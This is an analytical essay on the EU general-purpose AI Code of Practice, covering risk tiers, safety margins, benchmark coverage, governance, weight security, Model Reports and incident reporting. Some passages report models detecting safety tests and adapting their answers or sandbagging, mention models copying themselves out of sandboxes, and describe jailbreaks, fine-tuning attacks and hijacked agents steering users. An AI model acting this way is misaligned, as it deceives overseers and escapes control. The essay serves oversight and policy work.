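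The AI Office is also considering having outside evaluators work inside a company for an extended period, with access similar to an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, from 27 November 2026, invites experts to discuss these "embedded evaluations" at a workshop in January 2027. The questions include whether evaluators should see internal-only models and incident records, on what grounds a company could redact their findings, and whether a regulator should grade them. Such access could show how a company uses an unreleased model, which a few weeks of testing through an online connection might not. But evaluators who spend a long time inside one company may find it harder to stay independent, and the AI Office lists cooling-off periods and staff rotation as possible safeguards.

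### The lighter route for models that add no risk

Many new models are smaller or cheaper versions of existing ones. If a company can show that a model is "similarly safe or safer" with regard to a particular risk, it does not need external evaluators for that risk. It also does not have to give external evaluators free access after release.

The comparison starts with a safe reference model. This is a model that has been through the full process, or one that was already on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025. The company must know the reference model well, and must have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

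- the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm;
- it scores no higher than the reference model on simple benchmarks of general ability and of the abilities relevant to the risk, apart from negligible differences or small gains that add no material risk;
- the company knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

A small model distilled from a flagship might well pass, but a model with weaker safeguards might fail even with lower scores, because the third condition also covers safeguards.

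The rule for models from before July 2025 is a weak point because it could let OpenAI, for example, use o3 as a reference even though o3 was released before anyone could assess it under the Code. The requirement that there be no other grounds for concern limits the problem but does not replace an assessment. If a reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

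### How well public benchmarks cover the risks

Benchmarks save time, but they help assess risk only if they test the right abilities. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined six public benchmarks with 194,955 questions in total. Five were common in leading developers' technical reports, and the sixth was Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of very hard questions.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled which of the Code's capabilities and propensities each question tests. To check the labels, human experts classified a sample of 597 questions. The model's agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

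More than half of the questions tested whether a model hallucinates. Only 17 were about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capabilities, and 31 were about cyberattacks. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or automate AI research.

Prandi and colleagues then grouped the labels under the four specified risks. The last column below counts only the labels for capabilities that match the risk most directly.

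| Specified risk | All related labels | As a share of 194,955 questions | Labels for the most direct capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 16 |

The figure for manipulation is misleadingly reassuring. Most of it comes from questions about hallucination and bias, and the study counts a wrong answer to an ordinary exam question as a hallucination. It also counts a question with two labels twice. Only 642 labels, about one for every 300 questions, concern the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. The 844 labels for loss of control are similarly weak evidence, because 813 of them come from questions about misalignment that mostly test knowledge of ethical theories.

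The study left out coding benchmarks, specialised biology tests and the private evaluations that companies commission from groups such as METR and Apollo Research, so it does not show that developers fail to test for these dangers. Its list of 13 capabilities also omits the one in the final Code on serious infringements of fundamental rights. Its narrower conclusion, that a company cannot meet the Code's requirements by reporting scores on popular general benchmarks, is well supported. For the lighter route, the company needs tests designed for the particular risk.

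### Models that recognise tests

Even a well-designed test can mislead if the model recognises it and behaves differently. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (December 2026) reported that OpenAI's newer models can often tell when they are being tested, and may then give the answers that evaluators expect. Britain's AI Security Institute found a related problem in its tests of unreleased models. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening.

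The Code lists the ability to recognise an evaluation among the capabilities that can give rise to systemic risk, and its definition of deception includes a model that detects a test and deliberately does badly. Testers must use state-of-the-art methods to reduce the risk of a model deceiving them in this way. If later developments seriously undermine earlier results, the company must update its report to the AI Office.

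Even when a model detects that it is being tested, a successful cyberattack in the test is good evidence of danger, because a model cannot fake an ability it lacks. A failed attack is weaker evidence of safety, because the model may have performed below its ability. This matters particularly for the lighter route, where low scores lead to less scrutiny.

The problem is worst for loss of control, where the company needs to know what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. Testers can retrain a model to try harder, which can uncover hidden abilities, but retraining may also change the tendencies they want to measure. More realistic tests help, since a model can detect a test from inconsistent data or tool responses. OpenAI also monitors models during training and internal use, and the Code requires monitoring after release. None of these methods is as good as a reliable test before release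 at finding a problem before the model can cause harm outside the company.

### Who in the company is responsible

Commitment 8 divides the management of systemic risk into four responsibilities, and the Framework has to describe who holds them. The Code presumes that a company complies if it arranges them roughly as follows, where this suits the risks of its models:

- a board committee or another suitable independent body oversees how the company manages risk;
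- executives who run the risky work, such as the head of research, own the risks and manage them day to day;
- at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work, and must not also run research or products;
- an internal auditor or similar person, with outside help as appropriate, checks the arrangements and reports to the board or another independent body.

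The head of research therefore cannot leave safety to a separate department, and at least one other executive also judges whether the research is safe. Smaller companies can use simpler arrangements, such as making one board member responsible for oversight.

The people in these roles need enough staff, money, information and computing power. Companies must also promote a healthy risk culture. Signs of this include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, reporting channels that people use, and no retaliation against employees who report concerns about systemic risk to the authorities.

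The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets these rules and compares them with practice in other safety-critical industries. It concentrates on the division of responsibilities, which it identifies as most in need of clarification, and provides a detailed checklist. It came out on 28 October, almost three months after enforcement began, so signatories had to set up their first arrangements without it. They must also decide for themselves who has the final say on a release, because the Code gives neither the chief risk officer nor the auditor a veto.

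## Risk tiers, acceptance criteria and the decision to proceed

To decide whether to release a model, a company needs an estimate of the model's risk and a rule for how much risk is too much. If it estimates that the model raises the yearly chance of a damaging cyberattack from 1% to 5%, for example, it still needs the rule to judge whether that increase is acceptable. Under Commitment 4, the company writes the rule itself.

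### What the criteria must contain

Measure 4.1 requires the company to set risk tiers for each systemic risk it has identified. It must define the tiers by what a model can do, and may also use the model's tendencies, estimates of probability and severity, or other suitable measures. For loss of control, for example, it could combine a model's ability to work unsupervised for long periods with how often the model deceives its overseers in tests.

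Tiers must be measurable, so "dangerous at hacking" would not be enough unless the company also specified which test results count as dangerous. At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached, which gives the company a next level to forecast and prepare for. If a new model reaches the highest tier, the company has to define a higher one.

A company can pair every risk tier, including the highest, with safeguards and treat the risk as acceptable once they are in place, so no tier has to rule out releasing a model. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) takes a stricter view. It argues that if attackers can remove a very capable model's safeguards, the model may belong in an unacceptable tier whatever its developer does. The memo reports on a meeting at Oxford of experts from government, industry, academia and civil society.

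A company may use other criteria instead of tiers only if tiers do not suit the risk and the risk is not one of the four specified systemic risks. For discrimination, the company could set a maximum difference in error rates between groups. The exception is useful because, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out, capability is a poor guide to some harms, including those to fundamental rights. The alternative criteria must be "appropriate", but the measure does not repeat the requirement that they be measurable.

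The Code does not explain why companies must use tiers for the four specified risks. The likely reason is that every signatory has to assess these risks, so compulsory tiers give the AI Office something measurable to check in every Framework. Without this rule, a company that found manipulation hard to measure could have replaced its tiers with a general promise to be careful. But the rule also applies where measurement is weakest. Caputo and colleagues consider damage to the information environment inherently hard to quantify, and the severity of a loss of control hard to quantify at least with current tools. A company can still set a tier by how often a model changes people's minds in an experiment, but that rate is only loosely related to harm to a democracy.

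The company must also explain how it uses its criteria and justify why they ensure that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. For example, if its second tier begins at 50% on a hacking test, it must explain why a model rated at 49% doesn't need that tier's safeguards.

Under Measure 4.1, a company has to find every identified risk acceptable, so a single unacceptable risk is enough to stop a model. The company cannot offset that risk by reducing another. In some other industries, according to Ziosi and colleagues, a company may accept a greater risk of one kind if it has reduced another by at least as much.

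The measure does not mention benefits. A company could argue that a model good at finding software flaws helps defenders, and include this in its estimate of harm, since better defence makes attacks less likely to succeed. It would be harder to argue that economic growth makes up for a higher risk of attack. Caputo and colleagues want developers and regulators to weigh benefits eventually, but think the methods for comparing them with risks are too immature.

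### The safety margin

When a company applies its criteria, it must include a safety margin to allow for three kinds of uncertainty:

- The source of the risk may change, for example because the model becomes more capable after the assessment.
- The assessment may be wrong, because testers did not bring out everything the model can do or because similar assessments have been inaccurate in the past.
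- The safeguards may fail, because someone gets around them or switches them off.

The Code requires a safety margin appropriate to the risk but does not specify its size. Caputo and colleagues would match the margin to the likely measurement error and make it larger in the higher tiers, where mistakes do more harm. They would also require stronger evidence from a company that wanted to reduce its margin in those tiers.

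Results from cyber tests suggest that margins should be wide. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) discusses a test in which a model attempts a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Performance improved by up to 59% when testers let models process 100 million tokens instead of 10 million, and it showed no sign of levelling off. A company that tests with few tokens could therefore badly underestimate what its model can do.

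Small samples add to the uncertainty. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts. Anterola and colleagues calculate that its true success rate could be from about 3% to 56%. Britain's AI Security Institute first reported that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later evaluation found 6 of 10. Chance could explain the difference, but a company relying on the first figure would have needed a large margin to allow for the second.

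In their April 2026 review, Ziosi and colleagues found that companies often apply capability thresholds without any safety margin.

### Proceeding with the model

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may develop a model, use it or put it on the market only if the signatory has determined that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. A company could therefore have to pause a training run or stop its own staff from using a model.

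If the risks are unacceptable, the company must make them acceptable, and make sure they will stay that way, before it proceeds. It must hold the model back, restrict access to it, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary. It must also add safeguards and repeat the full assessment.

The same duties apply if the company can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon be unacceptable. The Code does not define "soon". A sensible reading would depend on how long the company needs to build the missing safeguards, so that the duties start early enough for it to do so.

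### An illustration for cyber offence

The figures in this example are invented. A company tests its models on a set of hacking tasks that normally require an expert, and its Framework contains three tiers:

| Risk tier | Share of expert tasks completed | Safeguards required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 50% | The model refuses harmful requests |
| 2 | From 50% to below 80% | Also a filter against hacking requests, and stronger protection of the weights |
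| 3 | 80% or more | Also access only for vetted organisations |

A new model completes 38% of the tasks, which on its own would put it in tier 1. The company adds 10 percentage points because its testers may not have brought out the model's full ability, and another 5 because the model may improve after release. The total is 53%, so the company must treat the model as tier 2.

The company can still release the model, but only with the tier 2 safeguards. If it has prepared only for tier 1, it has to delay the release while it builds the filter and improves its security, then repeat the assessment. The model still counts as tier 2, because a filter does not change what the underlying model can do, but the risk may now be acceptable.

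The company also needs a margin for the filter. Its Framework requires the filter to stop at least 90% of skilled testers' attempts to get help with hacking. The filter stops 94%, but the company subtracts 5 percentage points for tricks that the testers may have missed. That leaves 89%, so the filter fails. After more work, the filter stops 97%, which counts as 92%, and the company finds the cyber risk acceptable. It may release the model once it has reached the same conclusion about the other risks and the overall risk.

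The company also plans an update and expects the updated model to complete 66% of the tasks. With the same 15 points added, the model would count as 81% and reach tier 3. If the company has no system for vetting customers, it can already foresee an unacceptable risk and must set up such a system before proceeding with the update.

The size of the margin decided the outcome for the first model. If the company had added 5 points for weak testing and 3 for later improvement, the score would have counted as 46%, and the company could have released the model with only the tier 1 safeguards. Even the larger margin may be too small. If the company had tested with 10 million tokens and the score rose by the full 59% at 100 million, the model would complete about 60% of the tasks before any allowance for later improvement. The AI Office therefore has as much reason to examine the margin as it has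 to examine the tiers.

### Whether a company's own criteria constrain it

In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely must have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Ziosi and colleagues stress that the Federal Aviation Administration, not the companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Under the Code, the company chooses the acceptable level of risk and is the first to judge whether it has met that level.

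The Georgetown University research centre CSET (2025) argues that the Code still constrains companies, because they define their criteria in advance and so cannot adjust them to suit a particular release. It notes that almost no company had previously defined an acceptable level of risk, which made it easy for commercial interests to outweigh caution. In the illustration, an executive who wants to release the model without a filter would have to break the company's own rule or rewrite it and explain why.

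Signatories must also justify their criteria, which constrains them further. According to Anterola and colleagues, California's SB 53, a state law on frontier AI, penalises a developer for failing to follow its own framework but sets no minimum that all frameworks must meet. The Code does not set a common minimum either, but it requires a signatory's criteria to be appropriate, so the AI Office can object to weak criteria even if the company follows them.

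CSET overstates how firmly companies have to fix their criteria. A signatory may update its Framework "as appropriate", and the Code sets no waiting period between an update and a release. The deadline for confirming the Framework, two weeks before release, does not clearly apply to later changes. On a lenient reading, a company could move the start of tier 2 from 50% to 60% on a Monday, release the model on Tuesday and send the AI Office the new Framework the following Monday. The company would have to explain the change, and the Office could challenge it, but by then people would already be using the model.

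A more basic objection is that a company can choose lenient criteria from the start. Caputo and colleagues argue that governments and public deliberation should determine how much risk society accepts, because the people exposed to the risk have no say in a company's decision. They expect companies to face the most pressure to cut corners on the most advanced models, which also pose the most risk. Anterola and colleagues add that if one company adopts a weaker threshold, its competitors face pressure to do the same.

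Lenient criteria are also hard to spot. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that biological risk evaluations are difficult to compare because companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. Martino Lena argues more broadly that the AI Office is enforcing the rules using definitions it has little power over. If one company's second tier begins at 50% on its own private test and another's at 70% on a different one, the Office cannot tell from the percentages which is stricter.

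Companies know their models best, as Caputo and colleagues acknowledge. This is the best argument for letting them decide how much risk is acceptable, but it is mainly a reason to let them choose the tests. In aviation, the regulator sets the acceptable accident rate and the manufacturer shows that its aircraft meets it.

Criteria set in advance therefore constrain a company that intends to be careful but comes under pressure before a launch. They do much less to restrain a company that is willing to impose a high risk on others and says so in its Framework. Under the Code, only the AI Office can restrain such a company, and its power to do so depends largely on how it interprets two terms.

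### What "appropriate" and "state of the art" let the AI Office demand

Both the tiers and the safety margin must be appropriate. The Code's glossary, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. Under the first recital, appropriate measures will often have to be at least state-of-the-art, unless a company can conclusively rule out the risk with something less advanced.

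This gives the AI Office grounds to challenge specific choices. If models that completed 60% of the hacking tasks were already helping amateurs break into real networks, the Office could object to a second tier that began at 95%. It could reject a safety margin that did not account for the known effect of longer test runs. If researchers developed a better way to estimate harm from test scores, it could ask why the company had not adopted it. Signatories must keep records for the Office that include their reasons for choosing a particular best practice or state-of-the-art method.

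The Code also says that its commitments should be read in light of their purpose. The European Commission's October 2026 report on responsibility for risk reads Commitment 8 this way, and also applies a principle of EU law that favours readings that give a rule practical effect. The same approach to Commitment 4 would count against a tier so high that no foreseeable model could reach it. The report also uses the principle of proportionality, which prevents the Office from demanding work out of all proportion to the risk.

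These terms are more useful for challenging a company's methods than its tolerance for risk. A company could use the best available methods, estimate that its model creates a 1% yearly chance of a cyberattack costing €1 billion, and declare this risk acceptable. Comparing its methods with the state of the art in risk modelling might show that the estimate is sound, but not whether a 1% chance is too high.

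Safety regulation in other fields offers one way to fill the gap. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* connects the Act's "state-of-the-art" and "acceptable residual risk" to the principle that companies should keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable". In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. The operator has to reduce any risk between these limits as far as reasonably practicable.

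If the AI Office adopted this principle, it could require a cheap and effective safeguard even for a model that already met its developer's risk acceptance criteria. A signatory could reply that Commitment 4 requires risks to be acceptable, not as low as practicable. The Office would also lack the two fixed limits that make the British system workable.

### Tiers based on capability or expected harm

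Caputo and colleagues define tiers by expected harm, or how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. In one of their examples, an 85% chance of minor harm and a 1% chance of serious harm are both acceptable, while chances of 95% and 5%, respectively, are not. They would use a set of harmful scenarios where numbers would be too unreliable, and capabilities alone only where scenarios do not work either. The Code reverses this order by requiring tiers to start from capabilities and making estimates of harm an optional addition, though the company must still consider its risk estimates when it decides whether to proceed.

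For misuse, Anterola and colleagues calculate the expected harm from one kind of attack as

E = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the harm from a successful attack. In the earlier hospital example, N is 10 and the model raises P from 0.1% to 0.5%. If a successful attack costs €200 million, the expected harm rises from €2 million to €10 million a year, so the model adds €8 million.

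A capability tier depends only on what the model can do, while a harm tier also depends on who wants to misuse it and what obstacles they face. If the number of criminal groups doubled, the added harm would double from €8 million to €16 million, even though the model had not changed. If the company instead restricted access so that only a tenth of the original harm remained, the figure would fall to €0.8 million. Two equally capable models could therefore belong in different harm tiers if one company sold access to anyone and the other vetted its customers.

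Harm tiers are closer to what the rules are meant to control. They also let a company compare safeguards by how much risk each removes and at what cost. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) calls capability assessments an "imperfect proxy" for risk and argues that regulators could agree more easily on limits set in terms of expected harm. Ziosi and colleagues make the related criticism that capability thresholds often leave out the wider threat, which makes it harder to decide which safeguards are worth having.

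But harm estimates need information that companies may not have. Caputo and colleagues note that governments are better placed to estimate how many groups are planning attacks and how skilled they are. Estimates also change with events outside the company's control, which makes harm tiers awkward for planning. Capability tests are easier to repeat and can give a warning before anyone has estimated the probable damage.

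Aviation can use a limit based on accident rates because engineers can test components separately and investigators study accidents. A fleet that flew 10 million hours a year with one catastrophic failure per billion hours would average one every hundred years. No comparable record exists for frontier models. Caputo and colleagues think cybersecurity is the most promising place to start, because many attacks become known and smaller harms from AI should appear before very large ones.

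### Attempts to measure the thresholds

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a six-step method for turning test scores into estimates of harm. The method is meant to make it possible to say, for example, that a model that scores above a certain level will, with 90% confidence, cause over $1 billion in damage a year. A regulator could compare that estimate directly with a limit.

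Anterola and colleagues applied this kind of method to cyberattacks. They estimated that unrestricted public access to a model with Mythos Preview's abilities would add about $68 billion a year to global cybercrime damage, which they put at $500 billion without AI. To reduce the added harm to $1 billion a year, access restrictions would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access.

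The calculation is a demonstration, since most of its inputs are the researchers' own assumptions. The $500 billion figure for global damage could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the calculation leaves out the help that AI gives to defenders. About 73% of the added harm comes from phishing and other common crimes, where defensive AI is probably most useful. Anterola and colleagues make a strong claim only about their finding that the harm from public access would exceed $1 billion. This finding holds across the whole range for global damage, but it still depends on their assumptions about how much the AI model helps attackers. At present, a method like this might show that a model is far above a limit, but it could not show whether a model close to the limit is above or below it.

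They found too little evidence to propose a number for biological weapons. They divide an attack into six stages and multiply the chances of success at each. If a model raised the chance of success at the planning stage from 20% to 80%, and an attacker had a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing the other five, the overall chance would rise from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 12,500. Most existing tests cover the stages where information is the main obstacle. Researchers have no agreed way to test how much AI helps with the later, practical stages, so the overall chance remains largely unknown.

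Capability thresholds avoid some of these problems, but they can also be hard to measure. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it was hard to be confident whether a model had passed the company's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having passed a similar threshold without definitive evidence. Under the Code, such caution could be part of the safety margin, but a threshold is barely measurable if developers can't confidently tell whether a model has passed it.

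Companies can make thresholds more precise by adding numbers. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) cites a few examples, including the developer Magic's threshold of a tenfold reduction in the cost of an attack. Most thresholds still lack probabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company a score of 10% for expressing its risk tolerance partly in numbers, and treated the company's capability thresholds as only a first step.

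A numerical tier also depends on the quality of the test behind it. The best models already solve about 93% of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, so a tier at 80% on that test would no longer distinguish between them. On CyberGym, which uses real software flaws, GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% in OpenAI's own setup, while the best result that Anterola and colleagues cite for the full set of 1,507 tasks is about 20%. Newer models may explain part of the gap, but OpenAI also used only a subset of the tasks. A Framework that names a benchmark and a percentage therefore has to specify the version of the test, the tools and the amount of computation allowed.

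AI that automates AI research could contribute to loss of control. For this risk, Anterola and colleagues would base the threshold on the pace of AI progress instead of an estimate of harm. They would measure how fast AI has been improving and treat a model as crossing the threshold if it breaks that trend. This is easier to measure than the chance of losing control, but it would miss a model that evaded oversight without speeding up research.

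### Adding up the overall risk

Signatories must also show that a model's overall systemic risk is acceptable. For example, if each of the four specified risks has a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and they are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is about 3.9%. A company that allowed up to 2% for each risk would find all four acceptable, but would still have to decide whether 3.9% was too much.

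Capability tiers cannot be added in this way, because tier 2 for cyber offence and tier 1 for biological weapons have no meaningful sum. Even with estimates of harm, a company would have to compare money lost to cybercrime with deaths from a pandemic and damage to public trust. The risks may also affect each other, since a model that is good at hacking could more easily escape its developer's control. Ziosi and colleagues describe the question of overall acceptance as underdeveloped, and note that companies' frameworks often omit it. The Code requires signatories to answer it but does not suggest a method, so this is probably the part of Measure 4.1 that they will find hardest to satisfy with more than a general assertion.

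The overall risk that developers assess under the Code is also that of a single model, while the public faces the combined risk of all models. Some developers judge a new model by how much risk it adds to what earlier or rival models already pose. Ziosi and colleagues warn that if this baseline keeps rising, total risk can grow without any single release looking unacceptable. If ten successive models each posed 5% more risk than the one before, the tenth would pose 63% more risk than the original baseline model.

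## Safeguards, Model Reports and incident reports

A company often finds a model's risks acceptable only if it assumes that certain safeguards work. Commitments 5 and 6 of the Code govern those safeguards, and Commitments 7, 9 and 10 govern what the company reports and records.

### Safety mitigations

Commitment 5 requires safety mitigations that are appropriate to the risk, suited to how the company releases the model, and robust against people who try to defeat them. The Code mentions jailbreaking, in which a user words requests to get past a model's refusals, and fine-tuning attacks, in which someone retrains the model to stop refusing.

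The Code gives examples without making any of them compulsory:

- filtering the training data;
- monitoring and filtering what users put into the model and what comes out;
- training the model to refuse certain requests or answer them unhelpfully;
- releasing the model in stages, for example to vetted users first;
- giving other companies tools to reduce the risks;
- techniques that provide quantitative guarantees about the model's behaviour;
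- techniques that help AI agents operate safely alongside each other, such as ways to identify them;
- newer methods, such as ones that make the model's reasoning more transparent or stop it from undermining its other safeguards.

Many of these safeguards work only while the company runs the model on computers it controls. Once the weights are available for download, anyone can run the model without the filters, and the company cannot see how people use it or recall the downloaded copies. Refusals still stop casual users, but a skilled user can remove them by fine-tuning the model. Filtering the training data has a longer-lasting effect because it changes what the model learns.

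A company deciding whether to publish a model's weights therefore has to judge the risk largely as if the safeguards were gone. In the earlier cyber offence example, the model counted as tier 2, for which the company's Framework required a filter and stronger protection of the weights. The company could sell online access to that model, but publishing the weights would break its own rules. The Code suggests holding the weights back at first, which lets a company learn from supervised use before it publishes them irreversibly.

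### Security against theft

Commitment 6 requires companies to protect model weights, because a thief who obtains them can remove the safeguards. Each company sets a Security Goal, which specifies the attackers its defences should withstand. These must include insiders and non-state outside attackers.

The glossary, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, describes the outside attackers as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals spending several months and up to €1 million. They already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company. If the operation lasts five months, the budget is up to €20,000 per person per month, which suggests a well-organised criminal group.

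The Security Goal must cover any attackers the company expects, taking into account what its models can do now and will be able to do. The Code does not expressly require protection against states, but a company whose model could help develop weapons would struggle to argue that no government would try to steal it.

Appendix 4 lists the defences by objective. Companies must keep intruders and malicious software off their networks, know where every copy of the weights is, and prevent unauthorised copying or access while the weights are in storage, in transit or in use. They must also limit which people and programs can access the weights, and check these permissions at least every six months.

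One of the listed measures limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A model with 405 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 810 gigabytes. If the limit were one megabyte per second, a thief would need more than nine days to copy it, which would give the security team time to notice.

The Code treats AI models as possible insider threats, so it calls for sandboxes (isolated computing environments) as well as background checks on staff. The sandboxes are meant to reduce the risk of a model copying itself to outside systems. Companies must also look for signs of tampering in the training data. They test their defences with simulated attacks, offer rewards for finding flaws and keep a team ready to respond to breaches.

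A company can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and it can phase in protection as a model becomes more capable. Commitment 6 applies until the company publishes the model's weights or securely deletes them.

Commitment 6 exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download, probably because a thief would gain little by stealing it. The exemption can cover more models whenever someone releases a better open model, so a model that needed close protection last year may need none under the Code today. The Code does not explain how to compare models with different strengths. A model could be worse than an open rival at most tasks but better at designing viruses, and exempting it would defeat the purpose of the commitment. The cybersecurity duty in Article 55 of the Act has no such exemption.

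### The Model Report

In the Model Report, the company must explain in detail why the systemic risks of a particular model are acceptable, including the safety margins it used. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold, and describe how it decided to go ahead with the model and whether outsiders influenced that decision.

In the cyber offence example, the company added 15 percentage points to the model's measured score of 38%, and tier 3 began at 80%. The justification would therefore fail if better testing raised the measured score to 65%. The filter had to stop 90% of attempts after the company subtracted 5 points from its measured rate, so the justification would also fail if a new test found that the filter stopped fewer than 95%. With both figures in the report, the AI Office could later check whether the justification still held.

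The rest of the report provides the evidence:

- a description of the model, its training, its expected uses and how the company intends it to behave, including the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's first message);
- the risk estimates, with a comparison between the model with its safeguards and the model when testers bring out its full abilities;
- all evaluation results that bear on the systemic risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
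- the safety and security measures, and the limitations of the safety measures;
- any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, or the reasons for not using an outside evaluator;
- the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months;
- developments that change the risks more widely, such as a much more efficient way to train models.

The random samples let the AI Office check why a model got its scores. A sample might show that the model failed a hacking task because of a fault in the testing software. The Office can ask for more samples if five are too few.

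The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the company places the model on the market. The company may redact only what national security law requires. If the Office considers that the company is acting in good faith, the company may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must provide an interim report without delay, with its reasons for proceeding and any wider changes in risk. For a release on 1 October, the full report could arrive as late as 22 October.

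The AI Office therefore does not approve models before release. It may receive the company's reasons on the day of release and most of the test results three weeks later, when many people are already using the model.

A company must update its Model Report if it has reason to believe that the report's justification has been materially undermined, for example because one of the stated conditions has been met or another company's similar model has caused a serious incident. If the company chooses to make a change to the model that requires an update, such as giving it new tools, it must complete a new assessment and the update before releasing the change. In other cases, it should finish within a reasonable time. The AI Office gets access to each update within five business days of the company confirming it.

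Companies must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months after release. A company can skip this update if the model has not changed, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" for every identified risk.

### Serious-incident reports

Commitment 9 requires companies to look for serious incidents involving their models, including in news reports and on social media. They must also tell users and other businesses how to report incidents. The deadline for a company's initial report to the AI Office, and to national authorities where applicable, depends on the harm:

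| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

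These periods start when the company learns that its model was involved, which may be long after the incident. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm, even indirectly, is enough to start them.

The initial report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its role. It also sets out the company's response and any action the company recommends to the authorities. A root-cause analysis can follow, and must examine the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed. The company must also report related patterns it has found through monitoring.

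Suppose criminals use a model to lock a hospital's files on 1 May, and the developer learns of its model's role on 20 May. If the hospital can restore its systems, the disruption is reversible, so the five-day limit for cyberattacks applies and the initial report is due by 25 May. The developer must then send an update at least every four weeks, the first by 22 June. If it resolves the incident on 30 June, its final report is due 60 days later, by 29 August.

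On 4 November 2025, the Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents. Its fields follow Commitment 9, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

It is less clear how serious an incident must be. The definition in Article 3(49) of the Act covers death and most of the other harms in the table, but not cybersecurity breaches as such. The Code adds those breaches, but its glossary gives the Act's definitions priority. If a model broke into another firm's network without causing lasting damage, its provider could argue that the Act did not require a report. A signatory would find this harder to argue, because the Code sets a reporting deadline for this kind of breach.

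As Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* points out, the Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents covers only high-risk AI systems, so it does not settle the matter. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act covered a recent incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face but may not cover future ones.

A near miss, in which a serious incident could have happened but did not, does not need its own report. It can still require the company to update its Model Report, and when the company reports a serious incident, it must include any related near misses it has detected.

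### What the public can see

The AI Office sees far more than the public does. It receives the Framework, the Model Reports and the incident reports. Under Commitment 10, it can also ask for detailed documentation of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards, and of the systems the company knows contain the model. Companies must keep this documentation for at least ten years after release, and their incident records for at least five. Under Article 55, as reproduced by SpringLex (2024), the Act's confidentiality rules cover any information the Office obtains under that article, including trade secrets.

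Companies have to publish only summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. A Model Report summary must describe in general terms the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards. The company can leave out commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. It does not have to publish a summary for a model that is "similarly safe or safer". The Code does not require companies to publish incident reports.

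CSET criticises these conditions for greatly reducing public scrutiny. The criticism is largely fair, because the company first judges whether publication is necessary. But the necessity requirement can also support a demand for more openness. Outside researchers can find mistakes that the company and a small regulator have missed, and businesses that build on a model need to know its limits. A company that released a new frontier model without a summary would struggle to explain why nobody needed one to assess the risks.

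### AI agents that act over long periods

The Code regulates the model inside an AI agent, and Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, doubt that this is enough.

In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending machine in an office. Claude found products and managed stock, but it lost money over the month by repeatedly selling metal cubes below cost and giving steep discounts to employees who asked. Newer models did much better when Anthropic repeated the experiment in its own offices, but the same system lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*. A test of a single sale might have missed the problem.

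Gardhouse and colleagues argue that filters and refusals work best against a single harmful request, such as one for instructions to make a weapon, and less well when harm results from many steps that each look harmless. For example, an attacker might hijack an agent that gives financial or health advice and gradually steer someone's decisions through answers that each seem reasonable.

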